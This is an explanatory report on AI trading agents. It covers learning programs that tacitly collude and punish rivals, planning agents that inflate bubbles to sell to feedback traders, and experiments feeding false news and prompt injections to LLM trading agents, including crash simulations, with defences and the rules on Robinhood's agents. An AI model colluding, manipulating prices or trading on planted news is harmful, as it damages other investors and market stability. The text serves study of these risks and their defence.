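The experiments use a version of a market model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. It has no order book. Informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Both send their orders to a market maker, who sees only the total and sets one price for everybody:

p = v̄ + λy, where y = x₁ + x₂ + u

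Here v̄ is the asset's average value, x₁ and x₂ are the orders of two informed traders, u is the noise traders' order, and λ is the amount by which each extra share raises the price. Heavy buying raises the price because some buyers may know that the asset is undervalued. An informed trader wants to buy a lot of an undervalued asset, but every extra share makes all the others more expensive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asset is worth $10 on average but $13 this time, and that λ is half a cent. Averaged over the noise traders' orders, the results are:

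| What the informed traders do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 200 each | $12.00 | $200 each |
| Act as a cartel | 150 each | $11.50 | $225 each |
| One breaks ranks | 225 and 150 | $11.88 | $253 and $169 |

In the first row, neither trader can gain by changing only its own order, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A cartel earns more, but each member is tempted to break ranks. Dou and colleagues measure how close traders come to the cartel with an index:

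Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If the two traders each earned $220, the index would be (220 − 200) / (225 − 200) = 0.8. An index this high means only 10% more profit than under competition here, because a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more.

Dou and colleagues add a group of contrarian investors, who buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above. (The paper calls them "information-insensitive", because they ignore news about the asset.) They could be small investors who trade on chart patterns, or pension funds hedging a short-term risk. The market maker now tries both to set an accurate price and to avoid being left with a large position, so the pricing rule becomes:

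p = [ξ / (ξ² + θ)] y + [ξ² / (ξ² + θ)] v̄ + [θ / (ξ² + θ)] E[v | y]

ξ is the contrarians' sensitivity to price, θ is the weight on accuracy, and E[v | y] is the market maker's best estimate of the asset's value v, given the total order y. Without contrarians, the price equals that estimate, as in Kyle's original model. If contrarians are very active, the price is close to v̄ + y/ξ and moves almost mechanically with the total order.

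In the main experiments, two Q-learning programs act as the informed traders. Each receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. Every experiment consists of 1,000 separate runs, and a run ends only when neither program has changed its strategy for a million periods.

### Punishing a trader who breaks ranks

When there is little noise and the contrarians are active, the price shows roughly how much the informed traders bought. In the example, a price near $11.50 indicates that both limited their buying, and $11.88 suggests that one did not. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price and aggressively after an extreme one. The trader who buys 225 shares therefore gains an extra $28 at once but gives up $25 in each later period of competition, so two such periods more than cancel the gain.

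Each program learns this by trial and error, without reasoning about its rival. Large orders look best at first, while both programs are still experimenting at random. Once both place large orders regularly, those orders earn little, and the programs lower their estimates of what such orders are worth. Through occasional experiments, they then find that small orders do better after a moderate price. If both place small orders, the next price is also moderate, so they continue to do so. After an extreme price, large orders are still the best choice, and placing them acts as a punishment even though nobody designed it as one.

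The evidence for this explanation is good. Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to the trained market. An order only 0.25% the size of an informed trader's usual order had no effect, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same burst of aggressive trading, as one would expect if the programs react to a threshold. When they forced one program to trade more for a single period, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual. When they hid the previous price from the programs, the index fell from about 0.75 to zero.

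### Caution learned from bad luck

Punishment fails when there is a lot of noise, because a trader can infer little from an extreme price about what the other trader did. It also fails when the contrarians are inactive. The market maker then studies the total order closely for information, so informed traders have to trade cautiously to keep their advantage, and noise again dominates the price. The programs still earn more than competitive profits in both cases, but for a different reason.

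Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps, the program makes a big loss, and its estimate of how profitable large orders are drops sharply. It then stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. A lucky large order makes the estimate too high, but the program repeats that order and soon corrects the error. Because large orders are more exposed to noise, both programs drift towards small ones, and each profits from the other's smaller orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence".

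| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Appears with | Little noise and active contrarians | Much noise, or inactive contrarians |
| Effect of more noise on the index | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | Raises it | Very little |
| Rival's reaction to a forced large order | Trades aggressively | None |

The index is therefore high at both ends of the noise scale and lower in the middle. Goldstein says in a 2026 summary of the work that collusion does not appear in the middle, but the 2025 paper reports some extra profit at every noise level.

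Both routes harm the market in much the same way. Prices reflect less of what informed traders know. In the example, an asset worth $13 trades at $11.50 instead of $12. Liquidity also falls, which in this model means a random order leaves the market maker with a larger unwanted position. The harm grows with the index, so extra noise increases it under the learning bias and reduces it under punishment.

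The gains from collusion are modest, though. With little noise and active contrarians, each program earned about 54 units per period, nearly all of it from the contrarians. Since collusion raised profits by about 10%, competing programs would have earned roughly 49. Most of the contrarians' losses come from trading against better-informed programs and would continue without collusion.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. Economists have used "tacit collusion" for decades without implying a secret agreement, and the punishment strategy does what an agreement would do. Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias, where neither program responds to the other. Dou and colleagues count this as collusion because the programs earn more than competitive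 profits and each could gain briefly at the other's expense, but they concede that some earlier researchers would not.

### Planning ahead to inflate a bubble

The programs described so far react to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied programs with a planning component, which predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains feedback investors, who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means. When feedback trading is strong, the planning programs learn to exploit it. Goldstein explains that after good news, they buy together and push the price above the asset's value. The feedback investors follow, and the programs sell to them as the price returns to that value. The programs can do the reverse after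 bad news.

Here the speculators first trade too much, which makes prices overshoot and become more volatile, whereas in ordinary collusion they trade too little and prices are slow to move. This resembles a pump and dump without the false claims, and it raises the same difficulty about intent as the learned spoofing described earlier.

This kind of collusion is also harder to coordinate. Once a large bubble exists, every speculator wants to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited them all at the start no longer suits any of them, a problem Dou calls time inconsistency. Punishment is weak too, because a speculator who refuses to help inflate the bubble may prevent a large one from forming, which leaves the others with little to withhold as punishment. The programs still overcame both problems by combining several price triggers, again without communicating. Goldstein thinks regulators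 may have more reason to worry about this than about ordinary collusion, because it threatens the market's stability as well as its accuracy.

### Forcing a trader to cheat

A high index shows what outcome the traders reached but not what sustains it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this directly. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to deviate for one period, and compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so in principle any difference comes from the forced move. Tran and Yu call the response enforcement only if the rival acts more aggressively than an agent not trying to punish would, and if the deviation then loses money.

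They applied this audit to a Kyle market and to a pricing game in which two firms sell similar products. Suppose both firms in the pricing game charge 1.81 and the auditor cuts one firm's price to 1.63. If the rival also moves to 1.63, it has matched the full cut. Even without collusion, a firm that cares only about current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut.

In the pricing game, Q-learning programs punished a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money. In the trading market, their aggressiveness was 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet a program could profitably trade more aggressively, and its rival never reacted. A program that valued only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously. This agrees with the 2025 paper, because the market that Tran and Yu describe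 has no contrarian investors, and Dou and colleagues also found only the learning bias in markets where contrarians had little effect.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. One of them, which had practised against copies of itself in the trading market, earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, roughly what a cartel would earn. The audit found that its rival's reaction to a forced move was exactly zero. The model had simply learned to order a number of shares equal to the asset's value as stated in its prompt, and it did the same when it had no rival at all. How collusive this habit looks depends on the amount of noise trading. Tran and Yu's formula for the index, which they base on trading volume instead of profit, is:

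Δ = [2I / (I − 1)] × (1 − b√I / s)

Here, I is the number of traders, b is the order per unit of value, and s measures the amount of noise. If two traders keep b at 1, raising s from 1 to 2 moves the index from −1.7, far more aggressive than competition, to 1.2, more cautious than a cartel, even though their behaviour has not changed.

In the pricing game, Tran and Yu trained one model against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each model with a copy of itself. The figures come from one training run per model.

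| | Trained against a copier | Trained against an undercutter |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a multiple of competitive profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% price cut | None | Matches it in full |
| Gain from making the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

An investigator with only the price records would see what looked like two identical cartels. In the first pair, each model had learned not to undercut because its rival in training would have copied any price cut, but neither model would punish the other for undercutting. The second pair did enforce its high prices, but weakly. Price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable, and enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs.

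Models that received instructions but no training rarely punished rivals for deviating, and none of the traders did, even when they could see each other's orders. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The other models' high prices often came from mishandling the numbers in the prompt. When Tran and Yu restated every price in a currency unit one-tenth the size, which should make no real difference, the price index moved for six of the seven open-weight set-ups they tested.

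### Would this happen in a real market?

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. That is true, but the results carry over only if the real market resembles the simulated one. Tran and Yu's models changed their behaviour when the currency unit changed, and many copied a "reference price" that the researchers added to the prompt. Real markets would differ from the simulations by much more than these changes.

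Such programs may learn too slowly to collude in real markets. Those of Dou and colleagues took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second in a market open six and a half hours a day, that would be between three and about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulators before using them, and that a full experiment took at most six hours on a large computer cluster. But their programs learned alongside the same rivals they later traded against, whereas a hedge fund has to guess what its competitors are running. Tran and Yu's results suggest that this difference matters a lot, because what a model learned depended on its training partner. Language models might need less practice, since Tran and Yu's learned to match price cuts after about 100,000 periods of play.

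The collusion may also be an artefact of simple algorithms. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports no consensus on whether learning algorithms collude, and describes an analysis that attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to simultaneous experimentation and slow learning. Tran and Yu found that the learning bias disappeared when a program also updated its estimates for orders it had not placed. A firm could make this change and would have a financial reason to, because its program is missing out on profit. Dou and colleagues respond that the bias is a general feature of learning from one's own choices, and that giving their programs more information about the past strengthened the punishment strategy. Better algorithms might therefore remove one route to collusion and make the other easier. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive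 Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) appears from its title to support this. However, Tran and Yu cite work in which neural-network pricing programs settled closer to competition than simple Q-learners did.

High profits should also attract competitors. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) points out that most of this research fixes the number of traders at fewer than ten, and often at two to four. When Dou and colleagues raised the number from two to nine, prices became more accurate and the index fell, although where collusion relied on punishment it fell only from four traders upward. They reply, in effect, that few firms have the data and technology to compete at this level. That may be true of the fastest trading, but a single capable newcomer could considerably weaken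 either kind of collusion. Where only a learning bias holds the traders back, the newcomer could trade aggressively and nobody would respond. Where the traders punish, the newcomer would repeatedly set off aggressive trading. The exception is a newcomer that uses the same software. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share their errors, in which case adding more of them would not make the market much more competitive.

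### A law that looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies to financial markets alongside securities law. American courts have long held that rivals who merely watch and follow each other's prices do not violate Section 1. European law also covers "concerted practices", a looser category, but still generally requires some contact between the firms. Goldstein traces this approach to the belief that people can hardly keep a cartel going without talking to each other. Another reason is that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices.

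None of this fits the simulated traders well. Their owners never spoke, and each asked only for profit. The punishment strategy at least resembles the way a cartel keeps its members in line, but the learning bias does not, and no law obliges a speculator to trade as aggressively as its information would justify. Rival firms that agreed to adopt one program because it trades cautiously would be engaged in an ordinary conspiracy, but they could also end up with the same program because it is popular.

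A well-known case involving human traders shows how much investigators have depended on evidence of communication. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The pattern started an investigation, but the Justice Department's 1996 case also drew on recordings of dealers' phone calls, a kind of evidence that two Q-learning programs don't leave.

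Language models leave a written record, but it can mislead. When Tran and Yu let traders run by one model exchange a message each period, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together. But no trader threatened another, and none responded when the auditor forced one to deviate from what the others were doing. In the pricing game, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A lawyer relying on the written record could therefore find apparent evidence of a conspiracy that no agent enforces, and could also miss real enforcement.

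Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. To do so, they could examine what the programs do, whatever their owners intended. A regulator with access to the programs could run Tran and Yu's audit in a simulated copy of the market. It should also change the scale of the numbers and run each program without rivals, because a program that behaves the same when alone is not colluding. Auditing a program known to punish would show whether the test works. The audit can miss a strategy that punishes only repeated offences, and a designer who knows the test can try to evade it.

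An exchange without access to the programs could look for natural versions of the experiment. It would check whether the large informed firms all trade more aggressively right after a burst of random orders pushes the price to an extreme. Such a pattern would be much weaker evidence, because firms have many honest reasons to trade harder after a sudden price move.

The right remedy also depends on which mechanism is producing the high profits. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity may stop them from punishing each other but can also worsen the learning bias. A regulator who saw only the high profits might impose such a limit on programs that were not punishing each other, and make the market less efficient.

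## False news fed to trading agents

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value. Prices recovered soon after the agency and the White House denied the story. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, point out that the hackers needed a trusted account, whereas an agent that reads the open web may act on a post from almost anyone. The attacker only has to give the agent a false reason to trade, without planting an instruction as in attacks that cause a payment.

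### How easily a false report changes a trade

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For one stock at a time, the agent received recent prices, technical indicators (statistics that traders calculate from past prices), its current holding and the news. It answered with an order to buy, sell or hold. The attacker in the experiment could post in public but could not see or alter the agent. Wang and Saxena recorded the agent's normal decision on each of 15 American stocks, added one false item to the news, and counted how often the decision changed:

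attack success rate = runs in which the action or the number of shares changed / all runs

In 150 control runs without a false item, the decision never changed.

| What the attacker added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
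| A claim that the mood has turned, without facts | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| Prompt injection | 13.8% |

The comparison with prompt injection is slightly unfair, because a quarter of the injections tried to misuse tools and this agent had no tools. Without those injections, the rate is 16.2%. The gap is still large, which makes sense because acting on news of an arrest is part of the agent's task, while the injected text it mostly ignored told it to abandon that task.

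Two of the false reports changed the decision on every stock in every run. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the sense of urgency from a report of an arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. The evidence for this is thin, since they tried each wording only five times, on a single stock. False facts changed every decision to buy. Invented indicators changed only 12% of those decisions, which the real indicators already supported, but 91% of decisions to hold.

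Larger models resisted some attacks. Invented indicators and false agreement between sources did not change GPT-4o's decisions, but false facts changed 93% of them. Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5, a reasoning model, is no better, because the two models' averages are 45% and 44%. However, GPT-5's rate was lower than GPT-4o's for false facts (43% versus 93%) and higher for invented indicators (60% versus 0%), though both differences were measured on only five stocks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false item was labelled as adversarial, but it did so 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline, as it would in a real attack.

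To estimate losses, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent's orders therefore could not move the market, and the paper does not measure a crash, despite its title. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000, and each false item of good news led it to trade about $16,000. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average, because prices were drifting upwards. Repeated false bad news cost it $309. The attacker controls the direction of the trade but not whether it makes money, and can profit only by holding a position of their own.

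### One false signal in a team of agents

Many published trading systems divide the work among several agents. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, traced false social media posts through such a team. Three analyst agents read social media, news and company accounts respectively. A coordinator combined their reports into a forecast, a controller applied risk limits, and an executor placed the order. Only the social media analyst read the false posts, so they could reach the coordinator only through its report. Sua and colleagues measured how far the posts moved each agent:

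belief shift = average of (forecast with the false posts − forecast without them)

Posts with a random mix of good and bad news did little harm. The table shows the heaviest one-sided attack, in which three-quarters of the posts the analyst read were false and hostile to the company.

| Design | Shift in social media analyst | Shift in final forecast | Change in the month's return |
|---|---|---|---|
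| One agent does everything | – | −1.39 | −5.4 points |
| One coordinator | −1.41 | −0.59 | −4.4 points |
| Two coordinators | −1.29 | −0.48 | −1.4 points |
| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −1.06 | −0.59 | −1.3 points |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two kinds of source | −1.28 | −0.40 | −0.8 points |

A coordinator more than halves the shift because two of its three reports contain no false news. In the last design, one coordinator compares only news and company accounts. Its output hardly changes, which reduces the shift in the final forecast. Sua and colleagues also credit the optimist and pessimist with limiting the attack, but the final forecast shifted as much as it did with one ordinary coordinator, and only the loss was smaller.

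These results cover only one stock, Apple, in November 2021. Apple's shares rose that month, so anything that made the agents more bearish cost them money. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved them money. When Sua and colleagues repeated the test with a second model, the three more elaborate designs again lost the least, but under the heaviest attack the single agent lost less than the team with one coordinator.

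Wang and Saxena also tested teams of agents. In this test, false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions and 74% of a team's when three analysts debated before the trade, apparently because the debate made one claim look like a consensus. The figure fell to 9% when the analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader. Wang and Saxena say this design raises almost no false alarms, but they measured this rate on ordinary news. They argue convincingly that nothing in the text distinguishes a false report of an arrest from a true one. Since the analysts all read the same feed, the team would probably discount a true report too, but the experiment did not test this.

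### Controls in 15 published systems

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic trading systems chosen from 127 candidate papers. It rated each system's published design on four criteria for robustness in a market crisis and five for security.

| Criterion | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices signs of a crash early | 0 | 5 | 10 |
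| Can stop trading without waiting for the model | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Contains losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recovers and adapts after a crash | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Checks its sources of market information | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Resists planted instructions | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Restricts the use of tools | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Protects its stored memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Contains an agent that someone has taken over | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Systems received full marks only where they lacked the risky feature, such as long-term memory that could be corrupted. Partial credit could mean little in practice. TradingAgents, the most popular of the systems, has a team of agents that can override risky trades, but they do so by exchanging messages, and the system takes over four minutes to reach a decision.

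Seven systems have published code, but outside the language model none of it enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once a holding's price falls to a set level). QuantAgent's code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. None of the seven can place an order as released, so a firm that connected one to a broker could add limits at that point. The ratings are also less objective than they look. A language model that assessed the same systems disagreed with Wang and Saxena on 53% of the ratings, although they say their scoring rules leave no room for subjective judgement.

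### How small sales add up to a crash

The review also contains the simulated market that the news experiment lacks. Wang and Saxena first gave three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole holding. They then simulated hundreds of agents that behaved like these models, in a market for one share worth $100. Each second the price changed as follows:

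new price = old price + λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The price impact, λ, starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when the market becomes volatile. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. A seller who steadily sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, therefore holds the price roughly $2.50 below $100 (200 / 80 = 2.5).

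Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares, but they respond to the headline within one four-minute decision cycle. If nearly all of them sell, they sell about 470 shares a second, enough to hold the price almost $6 too low. Chance clusters of sales push it down further, and the average low point was 9.6% below the share's value. Wang and Saxena count any fall of 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. In runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. An attacker who had sold borrowed shares beforehand could have bought them back cheaply.

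This is the herding described earlier, and limits on each agent do not prevent it. Each agent sold only the 300 shares it owned, worth about $30,000, and whoever sets the limit for one account cannot know how many other agents will sell.

The agents would do less damage if their mistakes were independent, because some would buy while others sold. But agents that run on one model share its training and its habits, and even different models tend to make the same errors. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this is:

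equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A result of 1.4 implies that ρ is about 0.68, and at that correlation even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

Timing also affects how many agents it takes to cause a crash. When each agent worked on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The number needed also grows with the size of the market, reaching between 2,000 and 3,000 agents in a market ten times deeper.

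### Would a mix of models help?

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that models differ a great deal. (This is a different Saxena.) Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts set the price:

price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared high forecast largely comes true. When all six agents ran on the same model, five of the 15 models tested produced bubbles, with prices above 300. Three kept the price at or near 60, and seven did neither.

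Mixing different models did not reliably prevent bubbles. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble. The models adapted to one another. For example, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among copies of itself, but switched to following the trend when it shared a market with five trend-followers. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse.

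*Machine Spirits* includes no news, so it cannot show how a mix of models would respond to a hoax. Wang and Saxena's three models also responded differently to price movements. DeepSeek often sold after large falls, Gemini sometimes bought, and Luna did nothing. But they responded to the headline in largely the same way, and a mixture of the three crashed the market as often as DeepSeek alone. Variety did help with some of the real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on the 2013 tweet, while Luna nearly always held and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation.

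Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet mentioned "the President", but in only 28% when it named Obama. Most of its other replies to the Obama version identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Those replies evidently relied on recall of the event, which would not help against a new false report. Ross et al., cited by Wang and Saxena, found that more capable models acted more alike when given the same misleading commentary.

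### Checking the news

A common defence against prompt injection is to separate instructions from data, so that the model treats everything in a news feed as information only. Sua and colleagues suggest testing this in trading teams. It is worth doing, but the separation does not stop a false headline, because the agent is supposed to treat headlines as information.

Checking the source catches some forgeries, but it would probably have missed all four of the hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed, which arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. The press-release hoax, a false announcement about the technology company Emulex in 2000, wiped out $2.2 billion of the company's market value in 16 minutes. In the replays, all three models sold in response to it every time.

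Corroboration is a stronger defence. When the simulated agents waited for a second source, the false headline had no effect. That is partly because Wang and Saxena assumed that no second source existed, whereas in reality another outlet may copy the first. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in at least 88% of runs. A genuine scoop also starts with one source, so an agent that waits for a second will trade after the price has moved. Wang and Saxena's news experiment suggests letting an agent act on unconfirmed news with only a small part of its money, but they did not test this compromise.

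### Halting the trades

Trading halts don't require anyone to decide whether the news is true. Wang and Saxena tested several halts with 400 DeepSeek agents, after the false headline and in a separate crash that an outside seller started. The figures are average maximum price falls.

| Control | False headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
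| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Position cap, and no trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |

The freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. It does not query the language model, because that would take too long. The existing American pause, called Limit Up-Limit Down, did much less. In the simulation, it stops trading if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the false headline never triggered a pause.

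An agent that stops trading at its loss limit does no further harm, but one that sells its holding pushes the price down and triggers other agents' limits. In simulations where agents sold at their limits, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

The freeze also interrupts trading in calm markets, where it halted the DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times an hour and the more active Gemini agents 2.4 times. A bigger uncertainty is who would adopt it. The simulation applied each control to every agent, but real agents belong to many owners and brokers, and one broker's freeze doesn't stop agents at another. Someone with authority over the whole market may have to require it.

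### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has been considering that possibility, and its concern has grown quickly. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall discussed how firms' AI models could endanger financial stability. Hall is an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to Britain's financial system. In October 2025 he still told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though herding was a potential one, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

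Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what would happen in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding. In June, Breeden told a central bankers' conference that the next technology surprise must not become "a test of financial stability" (*Agents of change*, 2026). She also said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. By July the Bank was exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

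By November, Hall's tone had changed. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's assessment that month also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

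Many professional traders think all this is premature. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), they argue that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but they may well be right about their own trading desks. The simulated crash, however, required only a few hundred small investors whose agents held the same share and read the same headline. Some retail brokers already let customers connect such agents to their accounts.

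## Robinhood's trading agents and the rules on market access

Robinhood, an American app-based broker with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers had to bring their own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and connect it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models operate other software. In September the company announced Robinhood Agents, a simpler version that runs inside the app. Regulators wrote the main rules on the orders these agents send before the agents existed, largely with faulty software and reckless traders in mind.

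### What a customer's agent may do

At launch, Robinhood (2026) limited agents to shares. An agent could look up prices and holdings, simulate an order to see any warnings, place an order and cancel it, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. It could not sell borrowed shares to bet on a price fall. The simulation was a separate tool, and the help page mentions no requirement to use it before placing an order. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood soon added options and said in July that crypto was next.

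The main safeguard is a separate account, which protects the customer's other money because the agent can trade only there. It does not protect the customer's privacy, because a connected agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all their Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer who buys shares with cash can lose no more than the account holds, but they can lose more through some options trades or by trading with borrowed money.

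A customer can tell a connected agent to trade without asking for approval. Robinhood Agents requires approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this off (Robinhood, 2026). An approval step is much safer if the broker's software enforces it, because planted text might cause an agent to skip a step that exists only in its instructions. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

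A planned feature called Loops will repeat a strategy around the clock. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested an early version, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day. Each run could place several trades. Few people would approve trades at that rate, so the customers whose agents trade most have the strongest reason to turn approvals off.

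By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but the tools include price look-ups, and most of the uses are probably not trades.

Interactive Brokers, a broker popular with professional traders, has long let customers connect their own programs to its trading software, and an AI agent can use the same connection. A read-only setting blocks orders from connected programs. The software also warns about unusually large orders, but customers can switch these warnings off for orders from programs. Customers set up more themselves and choose more of their own safeguards than they do with Robinhood.

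### The terms, and a letter to the SEC

Robinhood's terms place nearly all the responsibility on the customer, who must monitor the agent and accept "all risk" for its orders. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This disclaimer fairly describes an agent the customer brings from elsewhere, but it is less convincing for Robinhood Agents, where the company selects the models on offer and provides the tools and interface. The disclaimer also fits poorly with the launch announcement, in which Robinhood promised that support staff could review what a customer had asked for and what the agent did.

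On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and asked for answers by 31 July. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had approved or given guidance on the launch of products like Robinhood's trading agents, and whether it required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They also asked when an AI developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. Other questions concerned herding, false information and prompt injection.

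elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog, found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel one. The nearest thing to an answer came before the letter, in a May speech by the SEC's chairman. Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". As elmerdata.ai points out, this leaves open who has deployed an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects the two.

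### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital's failure shows why regulators care about the last check before an order reaches the market. Knight was a large American wholesaler, a firm that fills orders for retail brokers. Its order-sending software still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that this function relied on to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.

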